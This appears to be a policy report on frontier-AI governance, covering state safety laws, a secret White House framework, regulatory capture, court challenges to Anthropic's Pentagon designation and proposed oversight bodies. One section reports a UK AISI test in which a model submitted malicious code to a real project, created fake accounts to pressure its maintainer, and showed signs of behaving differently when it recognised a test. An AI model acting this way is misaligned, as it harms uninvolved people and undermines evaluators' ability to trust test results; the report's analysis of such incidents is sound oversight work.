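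In a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, State Senator Josh Becker said that California's legislators could not decide whether to follow or depart from federal standards that none of them was allowed to read (Becker, 2026, *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*). They were then considering SB 813, a bill on voluntary safety certification. Becker contrasted federal secrecy with the public handling of that bill, from which legislators removed a liability provision after consumer advocates objected. The contrast is fair for SB 813, but California also made important changes to another bill, SB 53, in private during its last weeks.

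### New York and Illinois

In New York, the decisive negotiations came after the legislature voted. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year, so the governor's staff and the bill's sponsors can rewrite it without new hearings. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53, according to a City & State New York report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI had lobbied for this, as had Leading the Future, a political fund with millions of dollars from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

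The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger terms when Hochul signed it in December 2025, but amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. New York also lost its audit requirement, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations strongly influenced by the industry. The new state office that will write the detailed rules should be more open, because New York agencies normally have to publish proposed rules for comment.

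Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, arguing that nobody had yet certified any auditors or settled how to audit a safety framework. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the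 framework is adequate.

The three laws have nevertheless ended up much alike. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in each. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from a group usually wary of regulation suggests that the laws took this form for reasons beyond the companies' success in keeping them light.

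### The White House meeting of 4 August 2026

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on the draft White House framework before the deadline of 1 August. A White House official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies, but did not name them.

On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to those three companies as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The text was already complete, so any company that had not seen the draft was briefed rather than consulted. Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, and that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

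Smaller laboratories and developers of open models worried that the framework would strengthen the companies that had helped to shape it. Developers working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one for review. Some thought that excluding open models would help developers trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. A public comment period would have given officials both arguments in writing before they decided, though it would not have settled which side was right.

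Companies that build on other firms' models also have a stake. Tom Chavez, whose firm super{set} founds and funds start-ups, gave a sworn statement in the Protect Democracy case. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026), he says that his earlier companies coped with demanding privacy laws because they could read them, but that he can't plan around a rule he can't see. One of his firm's new products sends each task to the most suitable frontier model, so it depends on models that the government might restrict. He adds that early-stage companies "do not have government-relations departments". Chavez does not name a company he decided not to found because of the framework, so his statement is better evidence of uncertainty than of lost investment.

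The public had even less access to the process. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said there was "no visibility" into which firms or organisations were shaping the framework.

The administration never asked hospitals, small software firms or outside researchers to comment on the unclassified parts, even for two weeks. Officials could reply that they had only 60 days and that very few companies build models powerful enough for the review. Those are good reasons to talk to the leading developers first, but they do not explain why the administration never consulted the others. On the available evidence, the framework met only the first of the four conditions for three companies, and it met none of them for anyone else.

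### Published drafts in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, routinely publishes draft AI rules. In April 2023 it gave the public 30 days to comment on its draft measures for generative AI services. The final version, issued in July, was much milder. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final measures require companies to take effective steps to improve the data and set no deadline for retraining. They also exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the public.

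Chinese lawyers, scholars and companies had criticised the draft along these lines, so the comments probably had some effect. Nobody outside the government can say how much, because the regulator published neither the comments nor its reasons for the changes. Officials may also have softened the measures because the leadership wanted faster growth. The duty to uphold "core socialist values" remained, and a commenter who attacked it would have taken a personal risk.

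Technical standards leave a better record of consultation. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, usually publishes a draft standard with an explanatory note and a table of earlier comments that shows which ones the drafters accepted. But many of the drafters work for the companies that will have to follow the standard.

China publishes drafts and gives the public time to read them, which the White House did not do for its framework. But China offers much less protection to people who object to a rule's purpose, and it does not publish a response to comments on its binding measures.

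### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means that regulation consistently serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's efforts. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a definition of this kind in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), partly because people were using the term for any decision that pleased a company. Under their definition, a critic who alleges capture has to show what the public interest required, that the rule departed from it, and that the industry caused the departure.

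A rule can be strict and still serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A large developer's support for a law is therefore poor evidence that the law is strict or fair. The concern about keeping out competitors is limited in Illinois because the audits apply only to large developers.

Researchers have tried to measure influence in several ways, the simplest of which is to count contacts. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters did this in 2011 for 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals for public comment, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with officials as public interest groups did. Counting contacts measures access, but not whether that access changed anything.

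In a 2006 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee read comments on 40 rules from four federal agencies and compared what each commenter wanted with how the rule changed between proposal and final version. The agencies tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for. This does not prove regulatory capture, since businesses can afford better evidence and may sometimes have had the better argument.

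Studies of AI policy are fewer and less precise. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews suggest what to look for, but they can't show how much companies changed any particular rule.

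Comparing a company's lobbying documents with later drafts of a law can provide some evidence of its influence. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained a paper in which OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3, an early language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Later drafts of the AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the comparison cannot show how much OpenAI contributed to the outcome.

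SB 53 is an unusually good case for testing the charge of regulatory capture, because the public has every version of the bill and an official statement that legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Industry pressure clearly caused at least some of the changes, but it is more debatable whether the public lost by them. The dropped audit requirement is the best example. Trade groups said in the Illinois debate that audits were premature because the profession barely existed. That was a serious objection in 2025, but California's audits would not have begun until 2030. Illinois now requires them from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Hiring an auditor is easier than passing an audit against a settled standard, but these dates make it hard to believe that 2030 was too soon. The charge of capture is therefore fairly strong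 for the audit requirement. It is weaker for the confidential treatment of internal risk assessments, because publishing them might help a thief or a competitor.

Nobody can run the same test on the White House framework, because the government has not published the draft, the three developers' comments or the final text. The secrecy also hurts the companies, which cannot show that they made no improper requests.

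### Using what the companies know

Officials cannot write sensible safety requirements without the developers' help, and an agency that refused to talk to companies would often require the wrong thing. Anthropic's engineers, for example, knew how its filter worked and which harmless requests a stricter one would block, and civil servants could not have learned this from published sources. Several people who commented on California's expert report doubted that the state had enough technical staff to regulate AI at all.

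What companies know is a good reason to consult them early and in detail, but it doesn't justify consulting only them or doing so in secret. Other regulators have used companies' knowledge while still letting the public check how they used it.

One way to make companies' influence visible is to publish their contacts with officials. Anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission in person about most pending rules must file a summary of what they said, normally within two business days. The White House office that reviews draft regulations publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders, including who attended. If officials had applied that practice to the AI framework, the public would have known in July which companies had commented, without the companies having to reveal much about their models.

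To limit conflicts of interest among advisers, the EU required the chairs of its working groups to be independent of the developers. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the government to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. A single briefing where each company gives its own views usually falls outside the act, but a standing group that gave joint advice might be covered.

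Such rules are harder to apply in a field with few experts, who change jobs often. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's 2025 report and worked on *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, works at the California emergency office that will receive the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* discloses all three moves. There is no sign that the moves affected its advice, and banning everyone with such links would leave governments with very few people to consult. Disclosure at least lets readers examine the relevant recommendations more carefully.

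Governments can also pay for expertise that does not come from the companies. The EU AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model even if it falls below the computing threshold. California has funded outside critics in electricity regulation for decades. When an electricity company asks the state's Public Utilities Commission for permission to raise its prices, consumer groups can hire lawyers and engineers to challenge the company's figures. If the commission finds that a group contributed substantially to its decision, it orders the company to pay the group's reasonable costs, which the company recovers from its customers.

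## Review by courts, legislatures and independent bodies

Review means that someone outside the deciding office can demand reasons and change the result, or at least make the office decide again. For example, a consumer group that thinks California's Public Utilities Commission has set an electricity price wrongly can ask a court to review the decision. If the commission only had to publish its reasons, the group could point out a mistake but could not force a correction.

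Courts review one decision at a time, and only when somebody sues. Legislatures and their auditors can examine a whole programme without waiting for a lawsuit. Expert bodies can check technical evidence that few judges or politicians could assess alone.

### What an American court can examine

The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. Since the airbag case of 1983, judges have looked for four faults:

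1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider.
2. It ignored an important part of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts its own evidence.
4. Its conclusion is so implausible that neither expertise nor an honest difference of opinion could account for it.

Judges do not decide which safeguard is best. An agency that loses in court can often make the same decision again with better reasons, but they must be its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the stated purpose, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived.

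Judges defer to officials on national security, but they still review whether a decision was arbitrary. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington found that the Pentagon had probably acted arbitrarily when it listed WuXi AppTec, a research and manufacturing contractor for drug makers, as a "Chinese military company". According to Ropes & Gray (2026), he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient and temporarily barred it from enforcing the listing.

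A developer could not use this test against an export order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions for judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. The textile maker Changji Esquel tried it after the department restricted exports to the company over allegations of forced labour in China, arguing that the act did not allow restrictions on human rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown that the department broke a clear prohibition in the statute, which is much harder than showing that officials probably misread it.

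The export regulations also let companies appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. An appeal would have been little use to Anthropic in June, because the under secretary reports to Lutnick, who signed the letter.

A constitutional claim is more promising because of *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. In September 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Neither CFIUS nor the president showed the company any evidence. The statute put the president's decision beyond judicial review, but the appeals court in Washington held that Ralls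 could still challenge the procedure.

The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. The court held that the government should therefore have notified Ralls of the official action, shown the company the unclassified evidence behind it and given the company a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could withhold the classified evidence, and the judges did not question whether the wind farms were dangerous.

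The same court applied the rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies on 18 August 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. The judges ruled that the Pentagon should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before finalising the listing. Officials may postpone these steps only if they show specifically how earlier notice would harm security. The Pentagon argued that a company with advance warning could hide its foreign ties by moving assets into new entities. But it did not explain why Hesai would do so, and Hesai already knew it was under suspicion because the Pentagon had listed it before.

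Anthropic would have had a reasonable claim under these rulings, since the June letter gave no reasons. The government could have pointed to urgency, because officials believed worse jailbreaks were about to appear. It could also have argued that nobody has a constitutional right to export, whereas Ralls already owned its wind farms. Anthropic's best reply would have been that, in practice, the order took a product off the American market and kept some of Anthropic's engineers from their work.

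### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The fullest court test of the government's power over a frontier developer is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which concerns limits that officials wanted the company to remove. According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked for a new term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do.

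On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March.

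The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts. In both, Anthropic argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against it for criticising official views on AI. The government replied that the dispute was about a contract. It said it could not trust a supplier that wanted a veto over military operations and might tamper with a later version of the model.

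Lin suspended the designation before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. The Pentagon's own rules made its under secretary for intelligence responsible for assessing the risk. Michael warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government later abandoned Michael's claim. Anthropic learned of the claim only through the lawsuit, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected it if officials had asked beforehand.

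The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad.

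The majority rejected the retaliation claim mainly because of the timing, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and moved against it only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

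| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law on defence procurement | A law on federal purchases of information technology |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the evidence support the designation? | No | Yes |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, nothing justified acting without notice | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

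The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. A domestic supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary", and the law in the Washington case expressly lets officials delay notice for urgent national security reasons. But the judges also disagreed about how much evidence to demand. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority required only that the Pentagon's fear be reasonable, while Lin wanted some sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

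The majority was right that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, and a commander may reasonably not want to depend on a supplier that objects to the mission. Those are mainly reasons to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon could do and Anthropic had offered to help with. The Pentagon told her that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem. Lin's closer reading also exposed a factual mistake central to the government's case, and finding such mistakes is one of the main purposes of review.

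For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

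### A developer's rights before the AI Office

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. When the Commission demands information, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand. Before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, the AI Office can hold what the act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

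The act borrows its other procedural rights from the EU's rules on unsafe products. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a decision against it. The decision must give exact grounds and explain how to appeal. In an emergency the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

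Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. In technical cases these courts leave the Commission some room for judgement, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. The courts can be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the litigation over that decision ended only in 2024, when Intel won on the main point.

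Under these rules, a developer in Anthropic's position in June would have been entitled to written reasons and an appeal. Other people have far fewer rights. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules, but this part of the act gives ordinary users no such right. If the AI Office accepted weak safeguards, a member of the public would struggle to bring a case, because EU courts rarely hear challenges from people whom a decision does not single out.

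### What legislatures and auditors can see

A developer has no reason to sue a government that asks too little of it, and the people at risk may not know that the requirements are too weak. Legislatures can investigate such cases. Congress can demand documents, question officials and refuse to fund a programme. Its members do not need a security clearance to see classified information, although the executive has considerable control over whom it briefs. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and this duty probably covers the NSA's classified test for frontier models.

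So far members of Congress have mostly written letters. They have asked Lutnick for his evidence in the June case, asked the White House for its framework, and asked why CAISI stopped publishing reports. An official can ignore a letter from individual members more safely than a committee subpoena, which normally needs the majority party's support.

In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse on software flaws, and suggested that Congress consider whether voluntary testing was enough. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described Congress as "missing in action". It also asked who would decide if the 30-day review ended in disagreement, which Executive Order 14409 does not settle. The House questioned Kessler after this criticism was published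 on 16 June, but Congress has still not passed a law in response.

The supply chain dispute shows how oversight can fail even when a statute provides for it. The defence procurement law requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth sent six identical notices without any such discussion. Congress did not ask for more. In a company's lawsuit, Judge Lin counted the omission against the Pentagon, enforcing a duty that Congress had created for its own benefit.

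The Government Accountability Office can inspect agency records, including classified ones, and could examine how the NSA chose its threshold, much as it once examined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules. It is less able to get records from the White House, which runs the framework. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, including the names of the people the task force had met.

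Inspectors general are watchdogs inside agencies who report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA each have one, but White House offices such as ONCD do not. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them.

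In Britain, a House of Commons committee can question ministers about UK AISI, and the National Audit Office can examine whether the institute spends its money well. The Commons committee does not routinely see secret intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is therefore unclear which members of Parliament could examine the institute's classified work.

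The press can fill some of these gaps, but only if it has something to check. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, says in a sworn statement for the lawsuit over the White House framework that reporters cannot test officials' claims about a text they have not seen (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026).

### How independent the expert bodies are

Legislators and judges need someone who can tell them whether the technical evidence is sound. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the June dispute went wrong because there was no trusted process for testing Amazon's claim about Fable 5. The claim helped take another company's product off the market, although no independent body had publicly confirmed it. Three existing bodies have some of the expertise to test such a claim, but each is tied to the government it would have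 to check.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | The EU AI Act |
| Independence | Part of the Commerce Department, with reported informal reporting to the White House | Part of a ministry | Members must be independent of AI developers, but the Commission selects them |
| Staffing | $10 million a year and no permanent director | About eight times CAISI's budget and more than 100 technical staff | Up to 60 outside experts, who serve part-time |
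| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Through the Commission, which can compel developers |
| Duty to publish | None, and officials paused its public reports in 2026 | None, though it publishes much of its research | Members' interests are public, but the act does not require the panel to publish its alerts |

The European panel has the strongest legal position. But the Commission does not have to investigate the panel's alerts, and the public may never learn of an alert the Commission set aside. A duty to publish each alert and the Commission's answer, with trade secrets removed, would make it harder for the Commission to ignore the panel quietly.

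CAISI is badly placed to review the Commerce Department's orders, because it is part of that department and, by Kessler's account, was responsible for the analysis behind the June order. It may have disagreed with the department about Fable 5's original safeguards, but it has not been free to say so publicly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also involved in the testing, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

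UK AISI has more money and publishes more, but a company that disliked one of its reports could refuse it access next time. There is no public evidence that this risk has changed the institute's findings, but nobody outside the government has a right to see its unpublished findings.

### The British test that reached a real project

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm had resulted.

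The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often, yet when researchers asked about such an attack separately, its answers often described it as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being in a test more often, so they may behave worse when a situation does not look like a test. Anthropic's own published assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

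The institute was open about an embarrassing failure, but the public accounts come from the body that ran the test and the company that made the model. The institute had reason to stress the model's behaviour over its own decision to allow internet access, while Anthropic had reason to do the opposite. Nothing suggests that either account is false, but an outside investigator could ask who approved the internet access, whether anyone warned against it and how long staff took to notice what the model was doing.

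In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes, including any mistakes by the regulator. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1975 because the board could not credibly investigate the department while belonging to it. The board cannot order changes, but the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Investigators of an AI test would also need access to the model and the logs, which they could currently get only if the institute and the developer agreed.

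### Whether review is too slow

Officials can object that review takes too long for a technology that changes every few months. The appeals court in Washington took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even after agreeing to expedite it, and Lin's final ruling took 171 days. By then Anthropic had released several newer models.

But review usually does not delay the government's action. The Washington designation stayed in force throughout those 200 days because the court refused on 8 April to suspend it. In refusing, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, as quoted on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When review is slow, the company and its customers therefore bear most of the harm from a mistaken order.

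Courts can also act quickly. Lin suspended the other designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the June export order lasted 18 days in total. Acting this quickly is also risky, because a judge who suspends a justified order could let attackers use a dangerous model while the case continues. The risk is greatest for models whose weights people can download.

The objection is stronger against a hearing before the government acts. The EU's normal minimum of ten working days would be too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals. Many legal systems handle emergencies by letting officials act first and requiring a review soon afterwards. An American mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out at once. The operator must obey, but can then challenge the order before a commission independent of the inspector's department. In Britain, a minister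 can issue an urgent warrant to intercept communications without a judge's approval, but a judicial commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends.

The law behind the Washington designation provides only part of this protection. It lets the Pentagon act at once and requires notice and a chance to respond only "as soon as practicable". Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March. On 17 April it asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The Pentagon reviewed its own decision and upheld it about seven weeks later, in early June. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court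 told*, reported that Anthropic complained of not hearing sooner.

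## Proposed designs tested on the June 2026 case

Anthropic had to ask the Pentagon to reconsider its own decision because no outside body was responsible for checking it promptly. Since June, several people and organisations have proposed assigning that responsibility for frontier models in general. Most of the proposals sound sensible in the abstract, so this section tests them all on the same problem, taken from the June dispute.

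A developer releases a leading model. Three days later, a rival tells the government that its researchers have got past the model's safeguards. The developer replies that the bypass is narrow and that weaker models can do the same work. Officials suspect a wider bypass will follow. Someone has to decide what to do about the model and how quickly to do it.

The two sides disagree about whether weaker models can match the result and how much risk of a wider bypass the public should bear. A competent laboratory could check the first within days by giving weaker models the same work, as Anthropic did, but the second is a judgement that no test can settle.

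### A review agency with emergency powers

Rasser, a former CIA officer, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models. The agency would have its own power to impose emergency remedies, so officials would no longer need to stretch export law. He also wants protections against regulatory capture, enough funding, and agreements under which allied governments accept each other's findings.

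In the test case, the agency would check the rival's claim itself and choose a remedy proportionate to what it found. It would give no special weight to the developer's assurances. It could also use results from UK AISI if allies shared findings. The statute would have to specify how long an emergency order could last and what the agency must publish.

Political misuse is a serious danger because the agency could lawfully take a product off the market. A president could appoint a loyal director and use that power against a company he disliked. Rasser accepts that an observer could suspect personal animosity behind the June order. But he thinks critics who expect a new agency to be captured or politicised have the problem backwards, because in June one company's unverified claim helped decide what happened to another's product, which he calls "the very definition of capture". He wants the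 agency to be better insulated than the June process was.

This design protects well against capture but less well against presidential control. Congress usually insulates an agency by giving it several commissioners with fixed terms. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several such bodies while their lawsuits continued. An AI agency would need protections that work no matter who runs it, such as orders that expire quickly and published reasons for its decisions.

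### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) appeared without a named author in November on the website of the Washington Sun, a news outlet. Its writers cite decades of national security expertise, but readers cannot tell whose it is or whether the writers have an interest in the outcome.

They want NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. Biosafety levels work this way. Scientists who study the Ebola virus, for example, must use a level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind. The AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

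Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities and would check safeguards while developers were still building a model. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Separate rules for military AI would require independent testing before use, and contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

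An examiner at Anthropic could have tried Amazon's prompts the same afternoon and searched the logs for anyone else using them. The published scale would also have narrowed the argument to whether Fable 5's filter, with its known bypass, still met the standard for a model as capable as Mythos 5. The government would have chosen that standard before any particular company was in trouble.

The proposal gives nobody the power to halt a model, sets no timetable for emergencies and offers no appeal. It also does not provide for public comment on the scale or require examiners' findings to be published. In June, an examiner who thought the filter fell short would have had to tell another official, probably Lutnick.

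Resident examiners are also vulnerable to capture, because people who spend years in a company's offices tend to adopt its point of view. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. The framework relies on the examiners' independence and narrow remit to prevent this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by limiting resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI examiners would face an additional temptation, because the company they inspect could offer them a much better-paid job.

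### Mandatory testing before release

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release. Developers and independent assessors would also test them. Governments would set the safety standards and make the important decisions, with help from industry.

Microsoft also wants legislators to agree in advance on a series of increasingly strict measures. Officials would begin with requests for information, further tests, extra safeguards, monitoring and conditions on deployment. If necessary, they could then restrict access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. Microsoft supports binding rules although it had not joined the voluntary pledge at the White House in September.

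Testing before release would have changed little in June, because government testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards at that stage and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass. The graduated measures would have helped more. Officials could have asked for the logs, ordered new tests and required closer monitoring while the model stayed on sale. In his letter, Lutnick skipped these milder steps and imposed a measure that shut the model down. Skipping them is sometimes right, so a law of this kind should let officials do so if they give a reason.

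The main drawback is delay, because every covered model would have to wait whether or not it was dangerous. Microsoft would limit the requirement to models that define the frontier and have governments build on existing tests. It also wants countries to recognise each other's assessments where their methods are equivalent, so that developers need not repeat the same test in several countries.

Those methods are still immature. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to another federal proposal because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. There was also no supply of certified assessors, and the institute expected the work to take several years. If the law requires testing before sound tests exist, officials may delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a perfunctory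 check.

### An industry body under government supervision

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the president's AI task force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Much would depend on its powers. The obvious American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them. A broker can appeal against a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

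An AI body could judge the technical claim quickly, because its members' engineers understand jailbreaks and have begun to agree on a scale for grading them. But it would rule on one member's complaint about another, and most of the remaining members would sell competing models. It might also lack the power to act at once. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision. A government supervisor would therefore have to order or confirm an urgent shutdown.

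Self-regulation carries the greatest risk of entrenching large firms, since they would write standards that smaller competitors had to meet. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers are already setting the standards for judging their own systems. Defenders of self-regulation usually argue that companies know the technology best and can revise a standard without waiting for Congress.

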